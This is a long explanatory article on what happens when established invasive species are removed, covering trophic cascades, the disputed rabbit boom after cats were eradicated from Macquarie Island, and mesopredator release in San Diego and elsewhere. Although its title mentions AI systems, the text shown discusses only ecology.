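# Ecological cascades after the removal of established invasive species, and what they suggest about withdrawing AI systems

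## What established invaders do, and how removing them can cause damage

An invasive species is one that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, to a new place, where it spreads and does harm. Rats crossed the oceans as stowaways and now live on an estimated 90 per cent of the world's island archipelagos, as Graham, Benkwitt and Jones report in *Species eradication for ecosystem restoration*. The brown tree snake reached Guam in the 1940s and eliminated nine of the island's eleven native land birds. Where conservation agencies can, they remove the invader completely, and native wildlife usually recovers. Sometimes, though, the removal causes new damage, because the invader had been eating, feeding or sheltering another species.

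Agencies take that risk because the harm is serious. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses the state of nature for governments. Its *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reports that people have introduced more than 37,000 species that now breed in their new homes, and that more than 3,500 of these have documented harms. Invaders contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions and were the only known cause of 16 per cent. Nine in ten of the extinctions in which invaders were a major cause happened on islands, where many birds and reptiles evolved without mammals hunting them.

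But removals also have a good record of repairing ecosystems. Graham and colleagues count more than 1,000 successful eradications of invasive mammals from islands, and they treat the bad surprises as exceptions. After these eradications, nearly 250 animal species recovered, returned or settled for the first time, across more than 180 islands. The useful measure of a removal is therefore its net effect compared with leaving the invader in place, because an island that no invader ever reached is rarely one of the options.

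### Invasive, established, eradicated, controlled

Biologists disagree about whether the definition of "invasive" should include harm. European Union law and IPBES both include it. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of biological invasions*, prefer to define the word by a species' capacity to spread. They point out that often nobody has assessed the harm, and that where somebody has, it can be hard to separate from the effects of pollution or lost habitat. The harm-based definition is more convenient for discussing eradication, since harm is the reason for paying to remove a species.

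A species labelled harmful can also be useful. Haubrock and colleagues cite two spinefoot fishes that have turned Mediterranean algal forests into bare rock but also rank first in Cyprus's fisheries by volume and value. The black locust tree damages native plant life, but it also holds soil in place and provides nectar for insects.

IPBES's *Glossary* defines a species as established once its population has persisted without people's help, or in spite of their efforts, for long enough to have lived through the region's typical extremes of climate. Predicting surprises from removing a species also depends on whether other species have had time to adjust to it. A snake species that arrived last month has few ties to anything around it, but after fifty years some animals may depend on it for food, and others may be scarce because of it.

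Eradication means permanently removing every individual from an area, in a campaign with an end date. BioHeritage's *Defining eradication*, from New Zealand, reports that eight countries responsible for 80 per cent of all pest eradications agree on this definition. Control keeps numbers down and has to continue indefinitely. Graham and colleagues describe an intermediate aim, "functional eradication", in which managers keep a population low enough, often at chosen sites, that it no longer does its damage. This is often the best achievable result on continents and in the sea, where new animals keep arriving from neighbouring areas.

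The choice between control and eradication affects the risk of surprises. Under control, the remaining invaders still eat some of what they ate before, and a manager who dislikes the early results can ease off. Eradication removes the invader's influence entirely and is meant to be permanent.

### Food chains and trophic cascades

A food chain is a series of species in which each eats the one below it, and each step is called a trophic level. Real communities are webs of many such chains, but one three-step chain is enough to show the mechanism. In the coastal waters of southwest Alaska, sea otters eat sea urchins, which eat kelp, the large seaweed that forms underwater forests.

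Two kinds of control could explain how much kelp there is. In top-down control, a population's predators keep it down. Otters keep urchins scarce, so the urchins eat little kelp. In bottom-up control, lack of food keeps each population down. Light and nutrients limit the kelp, the amount and quality of kelp limit the urchins, and the supply of urchins limits the otters. The marine ecologist James Estes and his colleagues began with the bottom-up view around 1970 and later judged it to be oversimplified or wrong.

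The two answers make different predictions about an Alaska without otters. If only light and nutrients controlled the kelp, losing the otters would hardly affect it. Overhunting in effect tested this. With the otters gone, urchins multiplied and stripped the kelp. *Complex trophic interactions in kelp forest ecosystems* (2004), a retrospective by Estes and his colleagues, attributes the earlier shifts between seaweed-dominated and grazer-dominated states to the overhunting of otters and their later recovery.

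That sequence is a trophic cascade, which UC Santa Cruz (2011), reporting on a later review by Estes and others, describes as a chain of effects moving down through the food chain. The effect reverses at each step, so fewer otters lead to more urchins, and more urchins lead to less kelp. Anyone planning to remove a predator therefore needs to know what is keeping its prey scarce, because the prey will boom once the predator has gone if the cause is predation, but not much will happen if it is hunger.

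This mechanism works the same way whether or not the species are native. LibreTexts' *Trophic Cascades* notes that an invader can become the top predator in a chain or eliminate the old one, and that some invaders have shifted cascades in ways that repaired a degraded ecosystem. Managers also rely on cascades. After they removed rats from islands in the Aleutians, shorebirds ate more of the invertebrates living between the tides, and seaweed cover recovered to the level on islands that had never had rats. Graham and colleagues report this as a success, and it follows the same three steps as the otter example.

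Some of the benefits start at the bottom of the food web. *Island restoration to rebuild seabird populations and amplify coral reef functioning* describes New Zealand islands where eradicating predators brought back seabirds. The birds' droppings fertilised the water near the shore and increased the variety of seaweeds. The same ecological links that make eradication so powerful sometimes cause unexpected damage.

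### Two questions to ask before a removal

In *Viewing invasive species removal in a whole-ecosystem context* (2001), Erika Zavaleta, Richard Hobbs and Harold Mooney give managers a way to look for those surprises in advance. They accept that eradications often have strikingly good effects, but object to removing a species without considering what it is connected to. They suggest that managers first ask where the invader sits in the food web and which functional roles it has taken over. A functional role is what a species does for others, such as providing food or nesting cover, and different species can fill the same role.

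In *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time*, Ballari, Kuebbing and Nuñez (2016) adapted the food-web idea to a small imaginary community of plants, plant-eaters, omnivores and top predators, some native and some introduced, then removed one invader at a time.

Removing an introduced predator allows the introduced herbivores it hunted to increase, which harms native plants and the native herbivores that eat the same plants. Native predators and omnivores benefit, so the result is mixed.

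In the diagram, removing the introduced plant-eater instead makes the native plant-eater decline, even though it has lost a competitor. This happens because the introduced predator is still there and now has to eat native prey.

Removing an invader can also cause damage when two introduced predators share the same prey and managers remove only one. The remaining predator becomes more numerous, and native animals end up worse off than when both predators were present.

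These webs are hypothetical, and Ballari and colleagues wrote that it would take more data to show that an invader's place in the web predicts the outcome. But the webs do show that, in principle, removing a harmful species may not benefit native species, because the outcome depends on which other species are present.

Zavaleta and colleagues made two predictions about surprises. The first is that they become more likely as the number of interacting invaders in a place grows. One reason is that the number of possible pairs rises quickly. Two invaders make one pair, five make ten, and ten make forty-five. Heavily invaded places are common. Roy and colleagues report that introduced plant species outnumber native ones on more than a quarter of islands. Ballari and colleagues observe that managers can often tackle only one invader at a time, which leaves the others in place to respond.

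Such a response can be delayed for decades. On the coast of the western United States, the amethyst gem clam, an introduced species, stayed local and scarce for more than 50 years. Then another invader, the European shore crab, reduced the numbers of a native clam that competed with it, and the gem clam became superabundant and spread. Roy and colleagues cite the case as an example of delayed invasion. Nobody had removed a species deliberately, but surveyors at any point in those 50 years would probably have considered the gem clam a minor concern.

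The number of invaders in a place is still only a rough guide to the risk of removing one, because invaders can also help one another. IPBES uses the term "invasional meltdown" when introduced species amplify each other's effects. On Christmas Island, the invasive yellow crazy ant caused a decline in the native red crabs, and the population of the giant African land snail, another invader, then grew rapidly. Removing one invader should weaken the rest where they mostly help each other, but it is dangerous where they suppress each other.

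The second prediction is that removing an invader in the late stages of an invasion will leave a role unfilled, because the invader has eliminated some native species and taken over what they did. Ewel and Putz (2004) list several such roles. Introduced trees and shrubs give birds somewhere to perch, and native ones may take a long time to grow as tall. Introduced pasture grasses carry the frequent, gentle fires that savanna needs, while the broad-leaved herbs that can replace them burn badly. Dense stands of one introduced plant can also keep out others. For the grasses, Ewel and Putz recommend continuing to use them as fuel while gradually converting the land to native species.

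How much a vacant role matters depends on whether a native species can return to fill it. If the native survives nearby, the gap may be short. On a remote island it may never close, because flightless insects, reptiles and weak-flying birds cannot cross the sea unaided. Graham and colleagues note that these groups have benefited when people reintroduced them. Isolation makes complete eradication possible on islands, but it also cuts them off from replacements.

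None of this is an argument for leaving invaders alone. Roy and colleagues insist that the benefits some invaders bring do not undo their harm. As a remedy, Zavaleta and colleagues propose making eradication one part of a wider process of assessment and restoration.

### How removal does harm

The two questions lead to five main ways in which taking out an invader can damage what remains:

- When a predator goes, the animals it ate can multiply and do damage of their own, which is called prey release; rabbits did this on Macquarie Island after managers removed the cats.
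- When a larger predator goes, a smaller one that it used to kill or keep away (a mesopredator) can increase and take more of the native prey the two had shared, which is mesopredator release.
- When introduced prey goes, native predators that lived on it lose food and may switch to native prey, which may already have been suffering hyperpredation, the heavier hunting that results when plentiful introduced prey supports more predators.
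- When a grazer or seed-eater goes, the plants it had kept down can spread, and those plants may themselves be invaders.
- When an introduced plant goes, native animals that nested or hid in it lose their shelter.

*Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?*, a study of foxes, eagles and pigs in California, introduces the problem with two examples, spreading weeds and smaller predators. The loss of shelter is easier to overlook because a diagram of who eats whom would not show it, which is a practical reason to ask about an invader's other roles as well as its place in the food web.

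These effects and the benefits of removal appear at different times. According to Graham and colleagues, plants often respond within one to three years of a removal, and birds and lizards that the invader hunted usually respond within five. Albatrosses and petrels mature late and return to breed where they hatched, so the extra nutrients they bring ashore can take 15 years or more to show up in an island's food web. An assessment in the third year could easily record the spread of weeds but miss the benefits from seabirds. Funding for monitoring tends to run out well before the slower effects appear.

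The removal method can also cause damage. Poison bait meant for rats can kill native animals that eat it, as well as scavengers and birds of prey that feed on the dead rats (secondary poisoning). Roy and colleagues warn that physical and chemical control, and badly regulated biological control (releasing a natural enemy of the invader), can all harm species other than the target. One way to distinguish this damage from the effects of losing the invader is to ask what would still happen if the invader simply vanished. Rabbits would still boom in number, but no hawks would be poisoned.

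Poisoning and cascades need different remedies. Managers can reduce poisoning by changing the bait or its timing, or by keeping vulnerable native animals in captivity until the danger has passed, and the deaths should taper off once the poison is gone. A cascade comes from losing the invader, so it can last for as long as the invader is absent. The two are easy to confuse in the field. If hawks decline after a rat eradication, the cause may be the poison, the loss of the rats, or both.

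## Macquarie Island: cats removed, rabbits multiplied

Macquarie Island is the best-known case of an eradication that seemed to backfire. Managers killed the last feral cats there in 2000, and within about five years rabbits had stripped many of the island's slopes of vegetation. But the supply of a virus that had suppressed the rabbits for twenty years ran out at almost the same time, and ecologists have disagreed since 2009 about how much of the damage came from removing the cats.

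The island is a ridge 34 kilometres long and up to five wide, about 1,500 kilometres south-east of Tasmania and roughly halfway to Antarctica. It has no trees or shrubs. Tall tussock grass and large-leaved plants called megaherbs cover the coastal slopes, and this vegetation evolved without grazing mammals. The Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service manages the island, and the Australian Antarctic Division, a federal agency, runs a research station there. Staff of the two bodies took opposite sides in the argument.

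### From the first cats to the last

Sealers found the island in 1810, and cats were living wild there within about ten years. Rats and mice came ashore by accident. In the 1870s sealers released rabbits for food, along with wekas, ground-dwelling birds from New Zealand. By the 1950s botanists were reporting serious grazing damage, and two of them predicted in 1960 that the island's grassland would not survive.

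Managers first tried to control the rabbits with poisoned oats in the early 1960s, with little effect. Myxoma virus, which causes the deadly rabbit disease myxomatosis, also failed in 1966, probably because the island had no insect to carry it from rabbit to rabbit. Managers then spent ten years releasing European rabbit fleas to spread the virus, and in December 1978 they introduced it successfully. They had to release it again almost every year because it did not persist well on its own in the island's conditions.

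*Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact* (Terauds, Doube and colleagues, 2014) provides the best record of what happened to the rabbits. Once a month, observers had used binoculars to count every rabbit they could see in fixed two-hectare plots. In 2010 and 2011 the team repeated some counts with a thermal camera and found more than twice as many rabbits, so they corrected the whole series upwards. They then used vegetation type to scale the counts to the island. The totals still leave out rabbits that were underground.

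On these estimates, the rabbit population peaked at about 355,000 (plus or minus 79,000) in June 1977. Less than ten years after the virus arrived, there were between 20,000 and 30,000 rabbits, and the population stayed at that level until the late 1990s. The tussock and megaherbs grew back.

When rabbits became scarce, the cats that had been living largely on them turned to other prey. Brothers and Copson (1988), in *Macquarie Island flora and fauna management*, thought that hungry cats were the main reason the weka population collapsed. Surveyors saw 326 wekas in 1976 and 11 in 1984. The collapse helped managers eradicate the wekas by 1989. Brothers and Bone (2008), in *The response of burrow-nesting petrels and other vulnerable bird species*, report that cats also preyed more heavily on petrels, native seabirds that nest in burrows, once myxomatosis had cut the supply of rabbits. Between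 1993 and 1999 the number of occupied white-headed petrel burrows on their monitoring plots fell by 20 to 30 per cent.

The Parks Service decided in 1983 to eradicate the cats. Serious attempts began in 1985, effort increased around 1996, and a federally funded campaign started in 1998. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, dates the removal of the last cat to 2000. Most other accounts agree, though a few give 2001.

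Rabbit numbers began to rise slowly in the mid-to-late 1990s, climbed quickly after 2000, and peaked in 2005 at about 221,600 (± 32,000). Terauds and colleagues also describe the rise as 20 per cent a year and as fivefold in about five years. These two figures conflict, because growth of 20 per cent a year would multiply the population by only two and a half in five years, so the population estimates are the better guide. By these estimates, there were seven to eleven times as many rabbits in 2005 as in the years when numbers were low, but still over a third fewer than in 1977.

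The exact size of the rise is uncertain. Until 2004, staff regularly monitored only eight plots. They added seven more in 2005 because rabbits seemed to be increasing fastest on the coastal slopes and terraces, which the old plots covered poorly. The thermal correction may also be biased, because it comes from years when rabbits had eaten much of the cover short. Observers may have missed a larger share of the rabbits in the tall tussock of the 1990s, in which case the estimates for the low years are slightly too low.

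### What the rabbits did to the slopes

The ecologist Corey Bradshaw, who had visited the island regularly since 1999 and was used to its rabbits, describes stands of tussock reduced to dried, matted clumps with tunnels dug right through them, on a scale he had not seen before (Bradshaw 2004). *Macquarie Island, its conservation and management* (Carmichael 2007) reports that surveys from 2005 to 2007 found more than 50 per cent grazing damage on most of the coastal slopes. A team led by Dana Bergstrom of the Antarctic Division compared satellite images and estimated that nearly 40 per cent of the island had changed by 2007, almost half of that moderately to severely, according to a press release reprinted in Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*. Complex plant communities had become short lawns or bare ground.

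Nobody in the later dispute doubted that rabbits had caused this. Managers had fenced off small plots in earlier decades, and megaherbs flourished in them while vanishing outside. Tussock roots also help hold the steep slopes together, and landslips followed where the tussock disappeared.

The damage spread to animals that do not compete with rabbits for food. Carmichael explains that without tussock over it, a petrel's burrow becomes lighter, colder, drier and easier for native predators to reach. Terauds and colleagues report that invertebrates in the island's streams were also affected. If the cats had in fact been keeping the rabbits scarce, this is the same three-step cascade as in the Alaskan kelp forests, with cats in place of otters.

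### The dispute of 2009

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) argued in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* that rabbit numbers rose substantially after the cats were eradicated, even though managers were still releasing myxoma virus, and that the removal had set off rapid change across the whole landscape. The claim attracted wide press coverage and made Macquarie Island a warning to conservation agencies.

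Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in the same journal, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, that four things had changed at about the same time. The cats had gone, but virus releases had also faltered, twenty years of regrowth had given the rabbits plenty to eat, and the weather may have helped them. Keith Springer, one of the team, worked for the Parks Service, which had run the cat campaign.

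Dowding and colleagues' main evidence concerned the supply of virus. No new stock reached the island from early 1999 to late 2000. The manufacturer made its last batch in October 2000, with an expiry date of April 2002, and staff used up the remaining vials over shrinking areas until 2006. Blood samples from live rabbits in 2004 contained antibodies to the disease, which means that many rabbits had, at least by then, survived exposure to the virus. Dowding's team accepted that this did not prove that the virus had weakened or that the rabbits had become resistant.

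The island's history also supports their argument. Cats had lived there for about 60 years before rabbits arrived, yet the rabbits still established themselves. The large rabbit peak of the 1970s also happened while cats were present and little was being done to control them.

Terauds and colleagues published estimates five years after the exchange. Comparing these estimates with the dates for the cats and the virus shows the overlap clearly.

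| Period | Cats | Myxoma virus | Estimated rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Present | Not yet established | About 355,000 |
| Late 1980s to late 1990s | Present, with growing efforts to remove them | Releases almost every year | 20,000 to 30,000 |
| 2001 to 2002 | Gone | Last batch, in date until April 2002 | Rising fast |
| 2003 to 2005 | Gone | Expired stock, used irregularly | Peak of about 221,600 |
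| Early 2010 | Gone | None since 2006 | About 136,000 |

Rabbits were abundant whenever there was no effective virus, with or without cats. A long period with a fully effective virus and no cats would show what cats had contributed on their own, but the record includes no such period.

*Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, by Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, answers the historical argument. When rabbits first arrived, the island had far more seabirds, so cats had plenty of other prey and enough rabbits could survive to found a population. Seabirds were still an important part of the cats' diet in the early 1970s. By 1997 they had largely gone from it and rabbits were the only dominant prey left, so cats may have suppressed rabbits more in the 1990s than ever before. This is plausible, and it makes the 1977 peak an imperfect guide to the effect cats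 could have on rabbits twenty years later.

The two teams also disagreed about what the cats' diet showed. Bergstrom's team calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, all or most of the rabbits then thought to be on the island. Dowding and colleagues objected that this ignored breeding. An average breeding female produced about 19 young in the 1974–75 season, so 2,000 females could add almost 40,000 rabbits in a year.

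Neither calculation settles the matter. The later, higher estimates of rabbit numbers mean that the cats could have eaten only a fraction of the population. But a predator can hold a population steady without eating all the young, because most young rabbits die anyway. The cats' effect depended on how many of the rabbits they killed would otherwise have survived to breed, which nobody had measured.

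Both sides could be partly right. Studies in dry parts of Australia, which Dowding and colleagues cite, found that predators can hold rabbits down when rabbits are already scarce, but not once the population has grown past a certain point. On Macquarie, the virus may have pushed rabbits low enough for cats to help keep them there. The two may also have reinforced each other directly, since a rabbit blinded by myxomatosis is easy to catch, and cats may have killed some that would have recovered. In that case, the boom can't be neatly divided into a share due to the cats and a share due to the virus, because the effect of losing one would depend on whether the other was still there. Dowding and colleagues noted that there was no evidence from the island for or against the idea.

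### Testing the reply's figures

Bergstrom's team first treated the virus as either present or absent. Critics said this hid the decline in supply, so for its reply the team obtained a yearly count of "hits", the number of rabbits staff struck with virus-soaked air-gun pellets to spread the virus. Hits dropped in 2000 but in later years were generally within or above their earlier range, which weakens the claim that releases had dwindled. However, the virus in those later pellets was out of date, so the team set the count to 1 for each year from 2003 to 2006.

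They then fitted statistical models to the years 1991 to 2006, using a lower and a higher series of rabbit estimates. The models predict the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers from whether cats were present and the number of hits. With the lower series, the absence of cats added 0.165 to the logarithm and each hit subtracted 0.00034. With the higher series, the figures were 0.248 and 0.00039. The effect of the cats was statistically significant with both series, but the effect of the hits was not significant with the higher one. Bergstrom and colleagues described the virus effect as small, and estimated that removing the cats had added about 20,000 or 40,000 rabbits, depending on the series.

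The two sets of figures are in different units, though. The figure for cats measures the whole change from having cats to having none, while the figure for the virus measures a single rabbit hit by a single pellet. Neither team published the comparison below, which is simple arithmetic on their coefficients. The absence of cats adds 0.165 to the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers, which multiplies them by about 1.5. Losing 1,000 hits adds 0.34, which multiplies them by about 2.2. On the higher series, the multipliers are about 1.8 for the absence of cats and 2.5 for the loss of 1,000 hits.

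The break-even point is about 485 hits a year on the lower series and 635 on the higher one. If managers normally made more hits than that, the models imply that losing the virus had a larger effect than losing the cats. If the normal figure was nearer 300, losing the cats had the larger effect. The team charted the yearly totals on a scale running up to 1,600, so the busiest years were probably well past the break-even point, but ordinary years matter more for this comparison. In either case, the reply's coefficients do not support calling the virus effect small.

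They do not establish that the virus mattered more, either, because the two changes are hard to separate without enough years in which only one had happened. Cats were present until about 2000, and the models treat the virus as fully effective until 2002, which leaves only a year or two with a working virus and no cats. After that, both are gone in every year, and no year in this period had cats but no virus. The estimates therefore rest heavily on a couple of seasons and on ups and downs in the number of hits.

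Rabbit numbers also respond with a delay. The number in any year depends strongly on the number the year before, so a population that started growing in 1999 could still be growing in 2004 because of conditions years earlier. Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The importance of integrating science and management*, objected that the original models treated cats as either present or absent, although the campaign had cut their numbers steeply from 1998 onwards. He concluded that the data were not sufficient to separate the causes.

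Kirkpatrick, a geographer at the University of Tasmania, also argued that the expiry of the last vials of virus in 2002 fitted the boom better than the death of the last cat. The later estimates weaken this argument. If rabbit numbers were already rising slowly in the mid-to-late 1990s, the rise began before the virus supply first failed in 1999, and roughly when the effort against cats increased. Regrown food or rabbits' resistance to the virus could also explain that early rise, and the counts from those years are too patchy to date it exactly.

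Weather is the least certain of the four factors. Autumns were warmer than average in four of the six years after 2001, which may have helped young rabbits survive. Brothers and Bone suggest that heavier rain had flooded burrows on flatter ground and driven rabbits onto the well-drained tussock slopes. That would help explain where the damage was worst, but not why there were so many rabbits.

After 2005, rabbit numbers fell from about 221,600 to about 136,000 by early 2010, although managers had done nothing new. Terauds and colleagues think the rabbits had probably depleted their food. Food was now limiting the population, but at a level several times higher than in the 1990s, and only after most of the tussock on the slopes had gone.

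Loss of the virus was probably enough to cause a rabbit boom, because the island had held about 355,000 rabbits without it, even with cats present. Removing the cats probably made the boom faster or larger, but nobody can now tell from the data by how much. The evidence therefore doesn't support the original claim that removing the cats was clearly the cause, or the view of Brothers and Bone, two researchers who had worked on the island's birds, that it played no role. The Parks Service's own account, written by Carmichael before the dispute began, lists resistance to the virus, the removal of cats and possible warming together.

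### Had managers seen it coming?

In 1996 the Parks Service wrote its plan for eradicating the cats. Dowding and colleagues point out that the plan included a warning that rabbits might increase, money for the virus and a goal of rabbit control. Bergstrom and colleagues reply that the warning was a single sentence. Most of the concern in the plan, they say, was that hungry cats would finish off the remaining seabirds if managers kept killing rabbits but left the cats alone.

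The two descriptions are compatible. Managers knew that rabbits needed permanent control, as Brothers and Copson had said in 1988, and they assumed that the virus would keep providing it. Kirkpatrick calls the end of production in 2000 totally unpredictable at the time of the plan. That may be true, but the plan depended on one product from one manufacturer, on an island where fleas had never spread everywhere and staff had to release the virus nearly every year. Removing the cats also removed whatever limit they had placed on rabbit numbers, so a failure of the virus would matter more afterwards.

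Managers could have responded faster once the virus supply had failed. Planning for the eradication of rabbits and rodents began in 2004, governments committed the money in 2007, and baiting began in 2010, ten years after the last batch of virus. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that other control methods and the funding would have come sooner if anyone had expected the cats' removal to have such a large effect. This criticism holds even if the loss of the virus was the main cause of the rabbits' increase, because either way there were many more rabbits and no working means of control.

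The 2009 paper put the cost of further conservation action at more than AU$24 million, and many readers took this as the price of removing the cats. Dowding and colleagues replied that the Parks Service had planned since 1991 to eradicate or control rabbits, rats and mice as soon as suitable methods existed. Most of the cost was for bait, transport and delivery, and would have been much the same regardless of whether cats were present or how many rabbits there were. Kirkpatrick agreed. Springer later put the final bill at about AU$20 million, against a budget of AU$24.7 million.

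The critics have the better case on this point, because rats were eating seabird chicks and eggs regardless of the rabbits, so the island needed the operation anyway. The rabbit boom may have brought the spending forward, since campaigners used the ruined slopes to press for funds. The additional harm was the loss of plants and nesting habitat for most of a decade.

Managers also could not have removed all the invasive species at once. Springer reports that, when planning began in the mid-2000s, the largest islands cleared of ship rats and house mice were about 1,000 and 800 hectares respectively, and Macquarie covers almost 12,800. Waiting for better methods would have meant keeping the cats for at least another ten years.

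### The birds on the other side of the account

Any fair judgement of the eradication includes the harm cats would have done in those ten years. A study from the early 1970s estimated that cats killed about 60,000 seabirds a year. Dowding and colleagues add that cats contributed to the extinction of two land birds found nowhere else and to the threatened status of six seabird species.

Multiplying 60,000 by the number of years since 2000 would overstate how many birds were saved, because far fewer seabirds were left to kill by the late 1990s and the cats ate mostly rabbits. The main benefit of removing the cats was that lost species could come back. Grey petrels bred on the island again in 1999, after an absence of about a century, during the final phase of the campaign against the cats. Blue petrels and fairy prions began to return from offshore rock stacks, where there had never been enough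 cats to wipe them out. Most of the surveys by Brothers and Bone end in 1999, so they predicted a recovery of the more common petrels but could not yet measure it.

Rabbits then reversed part of the gain. Brothers and Bone warned that some petrels would never fully recover unless managers removed the rabbits or kept their numbers low, because rabbits expose burrows by grazing and compete with the petrels for them.

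The results of removing the cats should be compared with what would have happened if they had stayed. The closest real example is Macquarie in the 1970s, before the virus, when the island had more rabbits than in 2005 and tens of thousands of seabirds died each year. Once virus production stopped, leaving the cats alone could well have brought back similar conditions. Abundant rabbits would have fed more cats through the winter, when most seabirds are away, and those cats would have been there to prey on the birds when they returned. Bergstrom and colleagues called the eradication much needed but criticized how managers had planned for its side effects.

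### Recovery

Managers removed the rabbits, rats and mice with a rabbit virus, poison bait and hunting dogs, and declared success in 2014. Botanists who measured long-term plots in the summers of 2012–13 and 2013–14 found that native vegetation had already recovered substantially in extent and variety. Springer reports that the main tussock grass and two of the megaherbs had regrown strongly wherever conditions suited them. A second tussock grass, once confined to a few sites, had spread more widely, and a native fern was also returning.

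Later photographs show the change continuing. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Vegetation recovery on Macquarie Island* compares the slope beside an east coast penguin colony in 2010, 2014 and some time later. By 2010, rabbits had eaten the tussock and the Macquarie Island daisy almost to the ground.

Seabirds have also gained. Springer reports that soft-plumaged, blue, grey, Cape and diving petrels were all breeding in greater numbers or more successfully, and that some had moved in from stacks that rats had never reached. Antarctic terns had shifted their nests from rock stacks to open cobble beaches. Northern giant petrels and kelp gulls, which had suffered from the poison, were recovering, but brown skuas, which had come to rely on rabbits, were not. Observers had also noticed many more spiders and moths, but nobody had yet counted them properly. Springer does not cover the streams,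 and he notes that a lack of money had held back systematic study of the island's changes.

The albatrosses show how long such effects can take to measure. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island albatrosses breed easier after rabbit eradication* draws on researcher Jaimie Cleeland's work with 20 years of records of marked birds (1995 to 2014), monthly estimates of rabbit density, and weather data. The records cover the rabbits' rise, peak and removal, and few other islands have comparable data. Vegetation on the albatrosses' nesting slopes has recovered rapidly since the rabbits were removed. The Division now attributes the rabbit boom to both the removal of the cats and the declining effectiveness of the virus, though its scientists once attributed it to the cats' removal alone.

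## Removing a top predator and releasing smaller ones

On Macquarie Island, rabbits, which eat plants, multiplied after managers removed the cats. Elsewhere, cats often live alongside rats, and *Cats protecting birds revisited* (Fan, Kuang and Feng, 2005) reports that both are present on at least 80 islands. Cats eat rats, and both eat native birds, so removing only the cats can cause mesopredator release, in which the rats multiply and eat more of the birds.

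Releasing a smaller predator differs from releasing prey in how it affects the species that managers want to protect. Cats affected Macquarie's tussock grass mainly by eating the rabbits that grazed it, so the grass had little to gain from their removal. Birds that live with both cats and rats certainly gain something when the cats are removed, but they may also lose something. Russell, Lecomte and colleagues (2009), in *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey*, set two conditions for such a removal to backfire. The smaller predator must become more numerous, and the extra harm it does must exceed the harm the larger one used to do, so an increase in the smaller predator does not by itself show that the removal backfired.

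"Mesopredator" describes a position in a food web, so the same species can be a mesopredator in one place and not in another. The coyote is the top predator in the canyons of San Diego but a middle-ranking one in Yellowstone, where wolves have returned.

### Coyotes, cats and birds in San Diego

The term comes from a study of those canyons. Housing had cut the native scrub of coastal San Diego into isolated patches, and birds that live only in scrub were disappearing from them. In *Reconstructed Dynamics of Rapid Extinctions of Chaparral-Requiring Birds in Urban Habitat Islands*, Soulé, Bolger and colleagues (1988) surveyed 37 patches ranging from 0.4 to 104 hectares and recorded which of eight such species survived in each. Residents told them which mammals lived nearby.

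The team gave each canyon a predator score, lowest where grey foxes lived and highest where there were coyotes but no foxes. They expected coyotes to help the birds by suppressing foxes and cats while rarely eating birds themselves. The area of scrub and the years since the canyon became isolated explained 86 per cent of the variation in the number of bird species. Adding the predator score raised this to 88 per cent, a statistically significant but small improvement. Coyotes were also most common in recently isolated canyons, which had had less time to lose bird species.

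Crooks and Soulé (1999), in *Mesopredator release and avifaunal extinctions in a fragmented system*, returned to 28 of the patches with a better test. They set out track-recording stations 250 metres apart and checked them for five consecutive days in each season of a year. They also surveyed the birds. Their combined index of visits by smaller predators (foxes, cats, opossums, skunks and raccoons) averaged 1.17 in patches that coyotes never visited and 0.52 in patches that they did visit.

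A patch without coyotes may differ in other ways, since coyotes prefer large patches and small ones have more houses, and so more cats, around their edges. Changes within a patch over time are therefore more convincing than comparisons between patches. In 13 patches coyotes came and went during the study, and the smaller predators were more active in the seasons when coyotes were absent. The size and age of a patch hardly change between seasons, so they cannot explain this pattern, which was clear for foxes, cats and skunks but not for opossums or raccoons.

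Crooks and Soulé also found evidence for each step in this process. Of 219 coyote droppings, 21 per cent contained cat remains, and coyotes killed a quarter of the radio-collared cats. Owners reported that each hunting cat brought home an average of 15 birds, 24 rodents and 17 lizards a year. About 35 such cats lived around a typical patch bordered by 100 homes, so together they would bring back about 525 birds a year. Some bird species had no more than ten individuals left in a small or medium-sized patch, so even a modest rise in hunting could eliminate them from that patch.

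Patch size and age explained 74 per cent of the variation in the number of bird species, and adding the presence or absence of coyotes raised this to 89 per cent, a much larger contribution than the 1988 score had made. But nobody had removed or introduced coyotes as an experiment, and the patches with fewer bird species lacked coyotes but were also generally smaller and older.

Cat owners also contributed to the effect, because 46 per cent of them kept their cats in more when they believed coyotes were about. Owners feed their cats too, so cat numbers don't fall when birds become scarce. Cats on an uninhabited island have no owners and must live on what they catch, so the size of the effect in San Diego is a poor guide to what would happen on such an island.

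### Larger predators elsewhere

Soulé and colleagues noted that small predators and omnivores can become four to ten times more abundant than usual where large predators are missing. Later work on other continents found similar patterns, although most of it also compared places with and without large predators instead of removing animals.

In Tasmania, disease reduced the number of Tasmanian devils in some areas but not others, creating something closer to an experiment. Feral cats were about 58 per cent more abundant where devils had declined, and a smaller native mammal suffered as a result. Devils limited the cats, which are recent arrivals, more strongly than they limited a native middle-ranking predator. A native top predator may therefore help contain an invader, which is a reason to be wary of removing the predator.

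In Borneo, small wild cats called leopard cats thrive in oil palm plantations where the larger clouded leopard has declined. *Loss of Sunda clouded leopards and forest integrity drive potential impacts* (2024) offers some evidence that losing clouded leopards contributed to this, with consequences for ground-dwelling birds. Plantations also suit leopard cats for other reasons, such as food and shelter, so the effect of losing clouded leopards is difficult to measure.

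The longest-running dispute is over Australia's dingoes. Farmers and land managers poison dingoes to protect livestock. Foxes and cats, which Europeans introduced, have contributed to the loss of many small native mammals. If dingoes suppress foxes and cats, poisoning dingoes harms the wildlife that foxes and cats eat.

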